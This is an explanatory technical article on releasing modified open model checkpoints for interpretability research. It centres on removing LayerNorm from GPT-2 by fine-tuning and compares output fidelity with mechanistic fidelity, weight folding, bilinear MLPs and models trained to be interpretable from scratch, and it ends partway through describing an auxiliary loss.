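# Releasing modified open model checkpoints for interpretability research: fidelity against analysability

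## What a modified checkpoint is and why researchers publish one

A checkpoint is a saved set of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) that others can load and run. A modified checkpoint is one that researchers have altered to make the model's internal workings easier to study, and then published. Researchers do this for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's outputs by the computations inside it. They take a source model that anyone can download, change the part that gets in the way of analysis, and train the model a little longer so that it recovers from the change. Some remove a component. Others force the model's attention or activations to be sparse, meaning mostly zero, or train a separate, sparser companion to match the source model.

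One such model is a GPT-2 that runs without LayerNorm, an operation that rescales vectors inside the model. Practically every large language model uses LayerNorm or a close variant. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) switched it off piece by piece in GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the four GPT-2 models OpenAI released in 2019, while continuing to train the rest of the model. According to Apollo Research's *Model Card for gpt2_noLN*, the downloadable model has 124 million parameters and loads through the standard GPT-2 software class. The file still contains the LayerNorm blocks, with settings that cancel their effect. Baroni, Khara and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2 in *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, presented at the ICLR conference in April 2026, and invited other researchers to try the models in their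 own experiments.

### What a transformer computes, and where LayerNorm gets in the way

GPT-2 is a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which in GPT-2 Small is a list of 768 numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream: the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. GPT-2 Small has 12 blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer). Neither overwrites the stream. Each reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back, so the vector that comes out at the end is a sum:

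$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{token}} + \sum_{l}\,(a_l + m_l)$$

where $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the outputs of the attention layer and the MLP in block $l$.

Attention heads move information between positions. GPT-2 Small has 12 of them in each attention layer. A head computes a "query" from the vector at the current position and compares it with a "key" from that position and each earlier one. The comparisons give weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to average "value" vectors from the same positions, then adds a transformed version of the result to the stream. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each of the resulting numbers (its neurons) through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get a vector that it adds to the stream. After the last block, an "unembedding" matrix converts the final vector into one score,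 called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

For someone trying to explain a prediction, the sum is very convenient. Multiplying by the unembedding matrix is a linear step, so it should be possible to split any logit into shares, with so much from this head and so much from that MLP. Interpretability researchers call this direct logit attribution. It would be exact if nothing stood between the sum and the unembedding, but LayerNorm stands there, as it does in front of every attention layer and every MLP. For a vector $x$ with $n$ entries it computes

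$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta,\qquad \mu=\frac{x_1+\cdots+x_n}{n},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{(x_1-\mu)^2+\cdots+(x_n-\mu)^2}{n}}$$

It subtracts the vector's own mean, divides by the vector's own standard deviation, then scales and shifts each entry by learned numbers $\gamma$ and $\beta$ (the symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication). RMSNorm, the common variant, leaves out the centring and the shift:

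$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x}{\sqrt{(x_1^2+\cdots+x_n^2)/n}}$$

Most of LayerNorm does not complicate analysis. Heimersheim points out that one can fold the centring, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ into the neighbouring layers, since they are linear steps plus a constant. The division by $\sigma$ cannot be folded in, because $\sigma$ varies from vector to vector and depends on every entry.

The problem appears even in a residual stream with three entries. Suppose $\gamma=1$, $\beta=0$, and the first entry after normalisation is the logit for "Paris". At first, the stream contains only an attention head's output, $(2,-1,-1)$. The mean is 0, $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$, and the logit is $2/1.41\approx1.41$. An MLP then adds $(0,3,-3)$, which leaves the first entry unchanged before normalisation. The stream becomes $(2,2,-4)$, $\sigma$ doubles to 2.83, and the logit falls to 0.71. The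 head wrote the same vector both times, but its effect on the logit halved because the MLP changed the other two entries.

The usual workaround is to freeze $\sigma$ at its value from the run in question and treat LayerNorm as division by a constant. The shares are then easy to read off again, but they are inexact. In the example, the frozen calculation puts the head's share of the second entry at $-1/2.83$, or $-0.35$. Removing the head and recomputing $\sigma$ raises the second entry from 0.71 to 1.22, so the head's actual effect was $-0.52$.

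GPT-2 Small has 25 LayerNorms, two in each block and one at the end, so an analyst tracing a path through several layers has to make this approximation repeatedly. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, the post that announced the modified model, Heimersheim called LayerNorm "annoying for mechanistic interpretability research" and quoted a remark by researchers at Anthropic about "reason #78" for hating it. A modified checkpoint builds the approximation into the weights, so the analyst no longer has to make it. One team does the fine-tuning, and others can load the result and measure how much worse the model has become. It is harder to measure whether it is still the same model in the ways that matter for interpretability research.

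### Matching the outputs and matching the mechanism

Output fidelity is how closely the modified model's predictions match those of its source model. Researchers usually measure it with cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability a model gives to the actual next token. Using natural logarithms gives the loss in nats per token. A loss of 3 nats means the model gives the right token a geometric mean probability of about 5 per cent.

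Loss compares each model with the text, and so compares the two models with each other only at one remove. A source model that gives the right word a probability of 0.5 in one sentence and 0.1 in another has the same average loss as a modified model with the two figures swapped. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence closes that gap. At each position it compares the source model's whole distribution over next tokens, $P$, with the modified model's, $Q$:

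$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{t}P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

It is zero only where the two models give every token the same probability.

Fine-tuning also changes a model even when nobody removes anything from it, so comparing a modified checkpoint only with the original can mislead. On OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages, Heimersheim measured a loss of 3.095 for the original GPT-2 Small and 3.000 for his best version without LayerNorm. The improvement came from the extra training on OpenWebText, as a matched control shows. This control, which the papers call "vanilla", is the source model fine-tuned on the same data for the same number of steps, without the alteration. Heimersheim's control reached a loss of 2.966, so removing LayerNorm raised the loss by about 0.03 nats.

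Mechanistic fidelity is the degree to which a modified model makes its predictions using the same internal computations as its source model. Testing it requires a description of those computations, commonly a circuit, which is a subset of a model's components and connections that suffices for a given behaviour. To find the components that matter, researchers often use activation patching, in which they replace an internal activation with its value from another prompt and measure the effect on the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) gives the example of running a model on "the capital of France is" while inserting activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is". If the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, the inserted activations matter for telling the two countries apart. The test does not detect information that both prompts share,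 such as the fact that the answer is a city.

A model can keep its output fidelity but lose its mechanistic fidelity, because different computations can produce the same answers. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer trained on modular addition that used a Fourier transform, whereas people add numbers by carrying digits. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't penalise a change of method, because cross-entropy loss depends only on the final probabilities.

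GPT-2 without LayerNorm has at least one documented change of this kind. The original contains a few "confidence neurons" in its last MLP. The team's post *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* explains that these neurons write in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost nothing, so they do not alter the ranking of the next tokens. They do change the size of the residual stream, so the final LayerNorm divides by a different number and all the logits shrink or grow together, which makes the prediction less or more confident. (The MLP in the three-number example worked in much the same way.) The team found the same neurons in the LayerNorm-free models, but fixing them at their average values there had virtually no effect on the loss. The mechanism had therefore disappeared, even though the neurons remained and the models' loss stayed close to the original's. Ordinary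 fine-tuning also weakened these neurons considerably in the matched controls, for reasons the team could not explain, so claims about mechanisms need a matched control as much as claims about loss do.

In return, researchers hope to gain analysability, which is how accurately, efficiently or completely a stated method can explain a model's computation. A claim that a checkpoint is more analysable must name the method. Baroni and colleagues found that removing LayerNorm makes direct logit attribution exact but does not improve the accuracy of attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. According to Sharkey and colleagues, many attempts to train models towards more interpretable activations have reduced performance and still allowed superposition, in which a network packs more features into a vector than the vector has dimensions.

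Tools for analysing unmodified models have fidelity problems too. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active features, ideally ones that a person can name. The reconstruction loses information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. An explanation based on the SAE's reconstruction therefore also describes a degraded version of the original model.

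### Studying the model in its own right

How much mechanistic fidelity matters depends on what the modified model is for. One use is to study it in its own right, as an example of a capable language model. Heimersheim put this use first. He proposed the LayerNorm-free GPT-2 as a "model organism for interpretability research", as the original GPT-2 Small is now, with the aim of "a full mechanistic understanding of *any* large language model". Nobody has fully explained any language model of this quality, so on that view explaining one with fewer awkward parts would be as much of a first as explaining the original.

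The term "model organism" comes from biology, where researchers study a few species in depth, such as fruit flies and mice, and apply the resulting tools and hypotheses to others. Sharkey and colleagues describe an ideal model organism for interpretability as open, representative of a broad range of systems, and runnable with little compute, with a repeatable training process on public data and several copies trained from different random seeds. GPT-2 meets only some of these criteria, but it is small and free to download, and researchers can check new results on it against many earlier ones. Altering it also takes little compute. Heimersheim's fine-tuning runs each took around two hours on a single data-centre GPU. By contrast, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) note in *NNsight and NDIF* that running a model with 530 billion parameters takes a terabyte of GPU memory, so researchers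 must spread it over many devices.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also measured how common small models are in interpretability research. For 184 papers drawn from a 2024 review, they recorded the largest open model each paper studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects on which guessing earns about 25 per cent. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent used models that score below 40 per cent, even though much stronger open models were available. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that engineering obstacles are one reason. They were presenting software meant to remove those obstacles, so they had some interest in that explanation, though the count does not depend on it. The current version of the paper is from January 2025, so the count does not cover research published since then.

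Sharkey and colleagues warn that concentrating on small models may favour methods that fail to generalise to the systems whose safety people worry about. The problem is worse for a modified GPT-2, which is smaller than current models and also lacks a part that nearly all of them have.

### Using the model as a stand-in

The other use is as a stand-in for the source model. Researchers analyse the modified model because it is easier to work with, and want the findings to be true of the source model. This use depends on mechanistic fidelity. Heimersheim wrote that nobody knew whether insights would transfer, that is, "whether the no-LN model is sufficiently faithful to the original model". He thought they might, since other interpretability techniques had transferred between models, but he wrote that techniques or insights transferring to larger models with LN "would be a bonus".

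*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* later uses looser wording, describing the four modified models as "drop-in replacements" for the GPT-2 family. That is roughly right for software, but a reader could easily take it to mean that findings about the modified models also hold for the originals. The confidence neurons are a reason not to assume that.

Claims about LayerNorm can also confuse the modified model with the original. The team concludes in its post that LayerNorm "does not play a large role in language modeling". *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, the ICLR version, is more careful in its abstract, stating that LayerNorm "is not essential at inference to maintain comparable performance in these models". The experiments support this narrower claim, which is about what GPT-2-sized models can do after fine-tuning. The broader claim could be read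 as applying to the original GPT-2, and Heimersheim's own results contradict that reading. When he froze every LayerNorm in GPT-2 Small at once, the loss either became NaN (not a number) or stayed far above 20, and further training did not fix it. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8. The original weights depend heavily on LayerNorm, even though other weights can perform nearly as well without it.

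## Choosing the smallest change that removes the obstacle

Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 changes what the network computes, because the weights depend on it. Many obstacles can be removed with a smaller change. A researcher can rewrite the weights without changing the function, approximate an awkward step during the analysis, alter the model and fine-tune it, or train a new model from scratch. Each option can remove more obstacles than the one before it, but is less closely tied to the source model.

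### Rewriting the weights but keeping the function

LayerNorm's learned scale and shift disappear with a little algebra. Write $z=(x-\mu)/\sigma$ for the vector after centring and division. LayerNorm outputs $\gamma\odot z+\beta$, and the next layer multiplies that by its weight matrix $W$ and adds its bias $b$. Multiplying entry by entry by $\gamma$ is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix, so

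$$W(\gamma\odot z+\beta)+b \;=\; \underbrace{W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)}_{W'}\,z \;+\; \underbrace{b+W\beta}_{b'}$$

A layer with weights $W'$ and bias $b'$ takes $z$ directly and gives the same output. Interpretability researchers call this folding.

Take a residual stream with two entries, $x=(3,1)$. Its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1, so $z=(1,-1)$. Suppose $\gamma=(2,3)$, $\beta=(1,-1)$ and

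$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad b=\begin{pmatrix}0\\5\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{so that}\qquad W'=\begin{pmatrix}2&6\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\quad b'=\begin{pmatrix}-1\\4\end{pmatrix}$$

LayerNorm gives $(3,-4)$, and the original layer turns that into $(-5,1)$. The folded layer turns $z$ into $(2-6-1,\,-3+4)$, which is also $(-5,1)$. Its weights are a better guide to what the layer responds to because they include the scaling by $\gamma$, which amplifies the second entry relative to the first. The second entry counts three times as much as the first towards the first output in $W'$, but only twice as much in $W$.

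The division by $\sigma$ can't be handled this way. If $x$ changes to $(5,1)$ or $(3,0)$, $z$ is still $(1,-1)$ and the output is still $(-5,1)$. A fixed matrix acting on $x$ could match those results only by ignoring both entries, and then it would give the same output for every input. But $x=(1,3)$ gives $z=(-1,1)$ and an output of $(3,7)$. With two entries, LayerNorm preserves only which is larger. With GPT-2 Small's 768 entries, it preserves the direction of the centred vector and discards its length, which no fixed matrix can do either.

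Centring is easier, since subtracting the mean is a linear step. Every layer that reads the residual stream subtracts the mean first, so one can remove the mean from the weights of every layer that writes to it, and no reader will notice. TransformerLens, an open-source library for loading language models and inspecting their activations, offers this rewrite along with folding. It has others, which TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* documents:

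- Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the library can subtract the mean from the unembedding weights. An analyst is then less likely to credit a component that merely raises all the logits together.
- A head's attention weights sum to one, so the constant part of its value vectors (the value bias) always adds the same amount to the layer's output. The library moves it into the layer's output bias: $b_O'=b_O+\sum_h W_O^{h}\,b_V^{h}$.
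- Only the product of a head's query and key matrices affects its attention pattern, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. An experimental option, off by default, uses singular value decomposition to choose a tidier pair, and does the same for the value and output matrices.

For RMSNorm, the scale is all there is to fold.

In exact arithmetic, these rewrites leave the model's predictions unchanged, but they change its weights and activations. The older TransformerLens loader folded and centred by default. Version 3 keeps the raw weights unless the user asks for the older behaviour. According to TransformerLens, its activations now match those of the Hugging Face model rather than those of the old loader. An SAE trained on raw activations may therefore encode a centred residual stream incorrectly, and two researchers studying the same GPT-2 checkpoint may report different activations.

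Rounding sets another limit, because computers store $W'$ to a fixed number of digits. At low precision, the folded model therefore differs slightly from the original, and the library advises against processing weights below 32-bit precision. The difference matters most in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of several MLPs and a tiny error can change which ones it picks. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* page reports a half-precision test on Mixtral, one such model, in which the absolute errors in the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002. The page suggests skipping the rewrites or raising the precision.

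Some rewrites do not work on some architectures. The loading code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* skips folding for OLMo 2, which normalises after each layer instead of before it. It also does not centre the unembedding of models that cap their logits with a nonlinear function, because adding a constant to those logits can change the model's output. Where the rewrites do work, any user can apply them when loading the model, so they seldom justify publishing a separate checkpoint.

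### Approximating during the analysis

The least intrusive remedy for the division by $\sigma$ is the usual workaround of freezing $\sigma$ at the value cached from the run under study. Heimersheim lists three interpretability papers from 2023 and 2024 that froze $\sigma$ in some form.

A cached $\sigma$ introduces no error on the run it came from, because the shares of the heads and MLPs still add up to the model's actual logit. At the final LayerNorm, the analyst also divides every share at a given position by the same $\sigma$, so it doesn't affect the ranking of the components. An error arises when someone treats a share as the effect of removing a component, as in the earlier three-number example. An analyst can measure that error by removing the component and running the model again.

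Confidence neurons are the clearest example of what this approach can miss. They affect the prediction by changing $\sigma$, so with $\sigma$ frozen, direct logit attribution gives them a share of nearly zero. *Re-Examining LayerNorm* shows more generally that LayerNorm can in principle serve as a network's activation function, using a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Freezing the scale there would remove the nonlinearity the network depends on. GPT-2 may use LayerNorm's nonlinearity for much less, because its MLPs have their own nonlinear function.

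Replacing $\sigma$ with one average for all tokens is a much bigger change than caching it. Heimersheim notes that $\sigma$ varies little between ordinary tokens, though it is far larger at the first position and at end-of-text markers. But putting the averages into every LayerNorm at once broke GPT-2 Small. Fine-tuning could repair the model when the replacement was more gradual, so he argued that freezing the scale "probably does not obscure important model behaviour". The success of fine-tuning is weak evidence about the original weights, because it changed them.

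The risk in this approach is that an explanation drawn from the modified checkpoint may not hold for the original model. The original is unchanged, so researchers can always test a doubtful result on it directly.

### Altering the model and fine-tuning it

When the approximation itself is the obstacle, the researcher can build it into the weights and train the model to work with it. The LayerNorm-free GPT-2 models were made this way. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports a loss increase of 0.03 nats for GPT-2 XL, the largest of them. Other researchers fine-tune models towards sparse attention or activations for similar reasons.

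An MLP's activation function is a harder obstacle than LayerNorm. It generally introduces interactions of every order between the inputs ($x_1x_2$, $x_1^2x_2$ and so on). It also acts on neurons one at a time, so an analyst can't freely switch to a more meaningful set of directions. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, propose doing without it. Their starting point is the gated MLP common in recent open models, which computes two sets of numbers from the input and multiplies them together:

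$$g(x)=(Wx)\odot\phi(Vx)$$

Here $\phi$ is the activation function, and a further matrix carries $g(x)$ back to the residual stream. Dropping $\phi$ makes the layer bilinear. If $w_a$ and $v_a$ are the rows of $W$ and $V$ for neuron $a$, then

$$g_a(x)=(w_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x)=\sum_{i,j}w_{ai}\,v_{aj}\,x_i x_j$$

Every output is now a weighted sum of products of two inputs, and anyone can read the weights of those products from the matrices. For a chosen output direction, such as the logit of one class, the analyst collects them in a symmetric matrix $Q$ and splits it into perpendicular eigenvectors $q_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

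$$x^{\mathsf T}Qx=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(q_i\cdot x)^2$$

For example, if the output is $x_1x_2$, the split gives $\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$. The pattern $x_1+x_2$ raises the output, $x_1-x_2$ lowers it, and the two don't interact. The split is exact and can be computed from the weights alone.

In a single-layer digit classifier, Pearce and colleagues kept ten eigenvectors per digit and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Chaining the decomposition through several layers makes the number of eigenvectors grow exponentially with depth, and they concede that this is unlikely to be useful on its own for realistic models with attention. In a follow-up, *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) found a small circuit in a language model that flips the sentiment of the next token after "not". They named the circuit's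 inputs and outputs using features from sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, so the analysis also misses whatever those features miss.

Most of this evidence comes from models that were bilinear from the start of training, and there is much less for existing models. *Weight-based Decomposition* reports, as a preliminary result, that TinyLlama-1.1B, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, can be fine-tuned into a bilinear variant with little data, reaching a loss close to what the team would expect from pretraining. The swap is still a large change. For Swish, a common choice of $\phi$, an input of 3 gives about 2.86, close to the 3 that a bilinear layer would pass on, but an input of −3 gives about −0.14 instead of −3. Fine-tuning has to compensate for this difference on every negative input. A good loss afterwards doesn't establish that the new model reaches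 its predictions the way TinyLlama did. GPT-2 would have to be altered even more, because its ordinary MLPs lack the second input matrix.

A bilinear model can be informative without being the original, as a puzzle from an interpretability challenge shows. The organisers had trained an image classifier on a hidden labelling rule, which contestants had to work out. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the same task and read the rule from one eigenvector: an image was labelled "true" when it resembled a particular handwritten 1 or its negative. They acknowledge that their method doesn't work on the challenge's original architecture. They could also confirm their answer only because the true rule was already known, and no one has such a rule for a language model.

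Simpler replacements are possible where an MLP's computation was already close to linear. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) replaces twelve middle-layer MLPs with linear maps, one at a time, starting with the layer whose replacement harms the model least. For each layer, it fits the map to 10,000 tokens by ridge regression, freezes it, and fine-tunes the rest of the model for 50 steps. A final 200 steps bring the total to 800. The attention layers, the remaining MLPs and the output layer stay trainable, which helps the model recover but also allows them to take over computation that the linear maps can't do. An analyst could then find a simple middle layer whose original function is now computed elsewhere in the model.

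### Training a new model for analysis

Researchers who train a model from scratch can change its architecture without having to preserve existing weights. An early example is SoLU, an activation function that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022. It multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax weight, so large activations suppress smaller ones. The aim was to make individual neurons represent recognisable concepts. The SoLU models also needed an extra LayerNorm inside each MLP, which Heimersheim describes as itself a hindrance to interpretability. TinyModel, a four-layer transformer that Nabeshima released in 2024, had no LayerNorm. According to Heimersheim, tiny models like it were the only language transformers without LayerNorm before he removed it from GPT-2.

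Guide Labs has since scaled the approach to 8 billion parameters. It released the model's weights and code in February 2026 with a post, *Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026), and published a full paper in August, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens. A concept module between the transformer and the layer that produces the logits splits the final vector into about 33,000 concepts with human-readable labels, about 100,000 concepts discovered during training, and a residual. These parts add up to the original vector, so each logit divides exactly into their contributions, and a user can strengthen or suppress a concept by editing its contribution.

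Guide Labs reports that the concept module accounts for over 84 per cent of token-level contributions. That figure includes the discovered concepts, so it isn't the share that people can already understand. The exact division also covers only the last step, in a module that holds 4 per cent of the parameters, and not how the transformer before it selects which concepts to activate.

The concept module seems to reduce capability only modestly, by the company's own measurements. Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it across three orders of magnitude of compute, and found a small penalty that didn't grow with scale. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10 per cent of the scores of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. They justify the effort by arguing that tools such as SAEs explain a model that nobody trained to make such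 explanations valid. That objection is fair, but training a different model doesn't make existing ones easier to understand.

Mechanistic fidelity compares a modified model with its source, so it doesn't apply to Steerling-8B, which has no source model. The versions without the concept module are controls for capability. They were trained on similar data, but Steerling-8B isn't presented as reproducing their computations. Its users lose nothing by this, since an explanation of Steerling-8B describes the model they are using, but the same explanation is only a hypothesis about how GPT-2 or Llama works.

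The starting weights therefore matter more than the kind of sparsity or simplicity a method seeks. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), groups feature-sparse, weight-sparse and attention-sparse training under interpretability by design. Some of those methods start from an existing model and some don't. Weight-sparse companions fall in between because researchers train new weights but tie them to a source model's activations.

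### Matching the change to the question

Choosing a change starts with identifying the step where the researcher's method fails. Removing LayerNorm doesn't help someone read an MLP's computation from its weights, because the activation function is still there. A bilinear MLP removes that obstacle, but it doesn't help if the calculation breaks at the final LayerNorm.

The next question is whether a rewrite, or a rewrite plus a cached $\sigma$, is enough. It is enough to rank the components that contribute directly to one logit on one prompt. But a researcher who wants to trace paths through many layers using the weights alone has no prompt, and therefore no run from which to cache $\sigma$. A model without LayerNorm would be useful to that researcher.

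If the conclusions don't have to hold for the source model, an altered or newly trained model is enough. If they do, an altered version can suggest where to look, but each finding then has to be tested on the original weights. When that testing takes as much work as analysing the original directly, the researcher would do better to keep the source weights and accept the approximation.

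## Removing LayerNorm from a pretrained model

No rewrite of the weights can absorb LayerNorm's division by $\sigma$, so removing LayerNorm means replacing $\sigma$ with a number that doesn't depend on the input. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni and colleagues call the replacement FakeLN:

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}+\beta$$

The constant $\bar\sigma$ is an average of the standard deviations that this LayerNorm has been dividing by. Dividing by $\bar\sigma$ instead leaves only a linear step plus a constant, which can be folded into the next layer's weights and bias.

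In the earlier three-entry example, $\sigma$ was 1.41 before the MLP wrote to the stream and 2.83 afterwards. FakeLN divides by the average, 2.12, so the attention head contributes $2/2.12=0.94$ to the logit for "Paris" in both cases, and the MLP no longer affects that contribution. The head originally contributed 1.41 and 0.71, so the swap makes the first value a third too small and the second a third too large. Fine-tuning then has to adjust the weights to compensate for errors like these.

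### Why the LayerNorms can't all go at once

When Heimersheim froze every LayerNorm in GPT-2 Small at once, the model became worse than random guessing and never recovered. A fixed average approximates $\sigma$ reasonably well for ordinary tokens but very badly for the first token of a sequence. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues saw the length of that token's vector grow from about 500 to 3,600, mostly in one attention layer. LayerNorm normally rescales the vector before each layer reads it from the stream, but using a single average for all positions leaves it several times too large. Many attention heads put much of their weight on the first token, so the error spreads to later positions.

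LayerNorm also limits errors that arise elsewhere in the model. If a vector in the stream is 20 per cent too long, the next LayerNorm cancels the excess, but a frozen one passes it on. The queries and keys are then each about 20 per cent too large and their products 44 per cent too large, which concentrates the attention weights too heavily on the highest-scoring tokens. The layer adds its output to the stream, and the next frozen LayerNorm doesn't correct that error either.

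Freezing one LayerNorm introduces one error while the others still work. Heimersheim found that the loss then jumped, sometimes to about 20, but returned to roughly its previous level after some further training.

### The procedure

GPT-2 has one LayerNorm in front of each attention layer, and its output feeds the queries, keys and values alike. The procedure first makes two copies of it, one for the queries and keys and one for the values, so that each can be frozen separately. GPT-2 Small then has 37 LayerNorms to remove instead of 25. The steps are:

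1. Fine-tune the model with every LayerNorm working, on its original training data or the closest open equivalent. For GPT-2 that is OpenWebText.
2. In the first block, replace the LayerNorm before the MLP with FakeLN, using a current average for $\bar\sigma$. Train until the loss settles, then do the same in the next block, and so on to the last.
3. Go through the blocks again and replace the LayerNorms that feed the queries and keys.
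4. Go through them a third time for the LayerNorms that feed the values, leaving more training steps between removals.
5. Replace the final LayerNorm, the one before the unembedding.
6. Keep training the model without LayerNorm, save the checkpoint with the best validation loss, and fold what is left of each FakeLN into the neighbouring weights where the architecture allows it.

Heimersheim arrived at this order by trial and error. LayerNorm was usually easier to remove from the MLP inputs than from the attention inputs. When he tried removing the final LayerNorm first, the loss rose very high and had fallen only to 3.138 after 400 steps. Removing it last caused a small bump in the loss. The order of the blocks seemed to matter less. In a test on the MLP inputs, different orders gave different intermediate losses but similar final ones. He didn't search the possible orders systematically,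 so a better one may exist.

He split the attention input because the value path was more sensitive to a fixed $\bar\sigma$, and training was more stable when he changed the queries and keys first. A plausible reason is that queries and keys only determine the attention weights, which sum to one however large the scores become. An error in the scale of the values, however, changes what attention adds to the residual stream by the same factor.

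### Five schedules for GPT-2 Small

Heimersheim's best run, version 4, began with 200 ordinary fine-tuning steps. He then removed one MLP LayerNorm every 20 steps, from step 200 to step 420. Next he removed LayerNorm from the query and key inputs from step 440 to step 660, again at 20-step intervals, and from the value inputs from step 680 to step 1,010, mostly at 30-step intervals. He removed the final LayerNorm at step 1,040, and the run ended at step 1,200.

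The first token and end-of-text tokens, which separate documents, needed special treatment because their vectors are unusually long. Before training, Heimersheim measured the average standard deviations on 16 OpenWebText prompts and kept a separate, larger average for the first position. The LayerNorms on the value path also used this larger average for end-of-text tokens. He had to remove these exceptions to fully remove LayerNorm, because a layer that divides by different numbers for different tokens is not a single linear map. In version 4, he removed the end-of-text exceptions at step 1,060 and the first-token exceptions at step 1,160.

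The table gives the step, or range of steps, at which each kind of LayerNorm or exception disappeared in his five published schedules.

| Version | MLP inputs | Query/key inputs | Value inputs | Final LayerNorm | End-of-text exception | First-token exception | Run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 300 | 200 | 200 | 850 |
| 2 | 50 | 100–320 | 350 | 400 | 500 | 700 | 1,000 |
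| 3 | 200–640 | 680–1,120 | 1,160–1,270 | 1,640 | 1,740 | 2,040 | 2,450 |
| 4 | 200–420 | 440–660 | 680–1,010 | 1,040 | 1,060 | 1,160 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 180–290 | 300–520 | 540–650 | 660 | 680–900 | 920–975 | 1,100 |

Each step processed 491,520 tokens, so a typical two-hour run of about 1,000 steps on one A100 GPU used about 500 million tokens. Versions 1 to 3 used a constant learning rate of $6\times10^{-4}$, while versions 4 and 5 used a warmup followed by a gradual decay.

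Version 1 removed the LayerNorms too quickly. All 12 blocks lost theirs at step 50, and validation loss never fell below 3.1. This version kept the exceptions until step 200 and its final LayerNorm until step 300, and it recovered, unlike the model with everything frozen. Beyond a certain point, spacing the removals more carefully made training more stable but had little other benefit. The other four versions finished within 0.014 nats of one another, even though version 3 took more than twice as long as version 2. Version 5 never removed two things in the same step, which avoided the large spikes but didn't produce the best model.

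Baroni, Heimersheim and their colleagues later found that the code for this method did not correctly apply the special treatment to the first position. Fixing the bug made the removals go more smoothly, but when the team dropped the special treatment at the end of a run, the loss almost always spiked and stayed high. Perhaps the bug had forced the model to adapt to the ordinary average early on, while the corrected code postponed that adjustment to the end. Anyone who reproduces the 2024 model from the written description alone may get different behaviour than the original code produced.

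### Scaling the method to GPT-2 XL

The early method worked on GPT-2 Small but failed on the larger models. Baroni and colleagues changed two things.

The first was the source of $\bar\sigma$. Heimersheim's averages came from the model as it stood before training, and standard deviations drift as the weights change. In GPT-2 XL the last value-path LayerNorm goes at step 716, by which time an average from step 0 may be badly out of date. Baroni and colleagues therefore recompute the average for every batch and fix it only at the moment of removal. For GPT-2 Large and XL they also smooth it with an exponential moving average:

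$$m_t=(1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}+\alpha\,\sigma_{\text{avg},t}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{avg},t}$ is the average over the tokens in batch $t$, $m_t$ is the running estimate, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the newest batch gets. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, a batch with an average 50 per cent above the running estimate would raise the estimate by only 5 per cent.

They also added an auxiliary loss, a second quantity for training to minimise alongside the cross-entropy:

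$$\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}=\lambda\;\mathbb E_{b,s}\big[(\sigma_{b,s}-\hat\sigma)^2\big],\qquad \hat\sigma=\operatorname*{mean}_{(b,s)\in\mathcal M}\,\sigma_{b,s}$$

- $\sigma_{b,s}$ is the standard deviation of the residual-stream vector at position $s$ of sequence $b$, measured where the stream enters the final LayerNorm.
- $\hat\sigma$ is the target, the average of those standard deviations over a set of positions $\mathcal M$, which leaves out first tokens and end-of-text tokens.
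- $\mathbb E_{b,s}$ averages the squared differences over every position, including the ones left out of the target.
- $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. It was 0.1 for Small and Medium, 0.03 for Large and 0.01 for XL.

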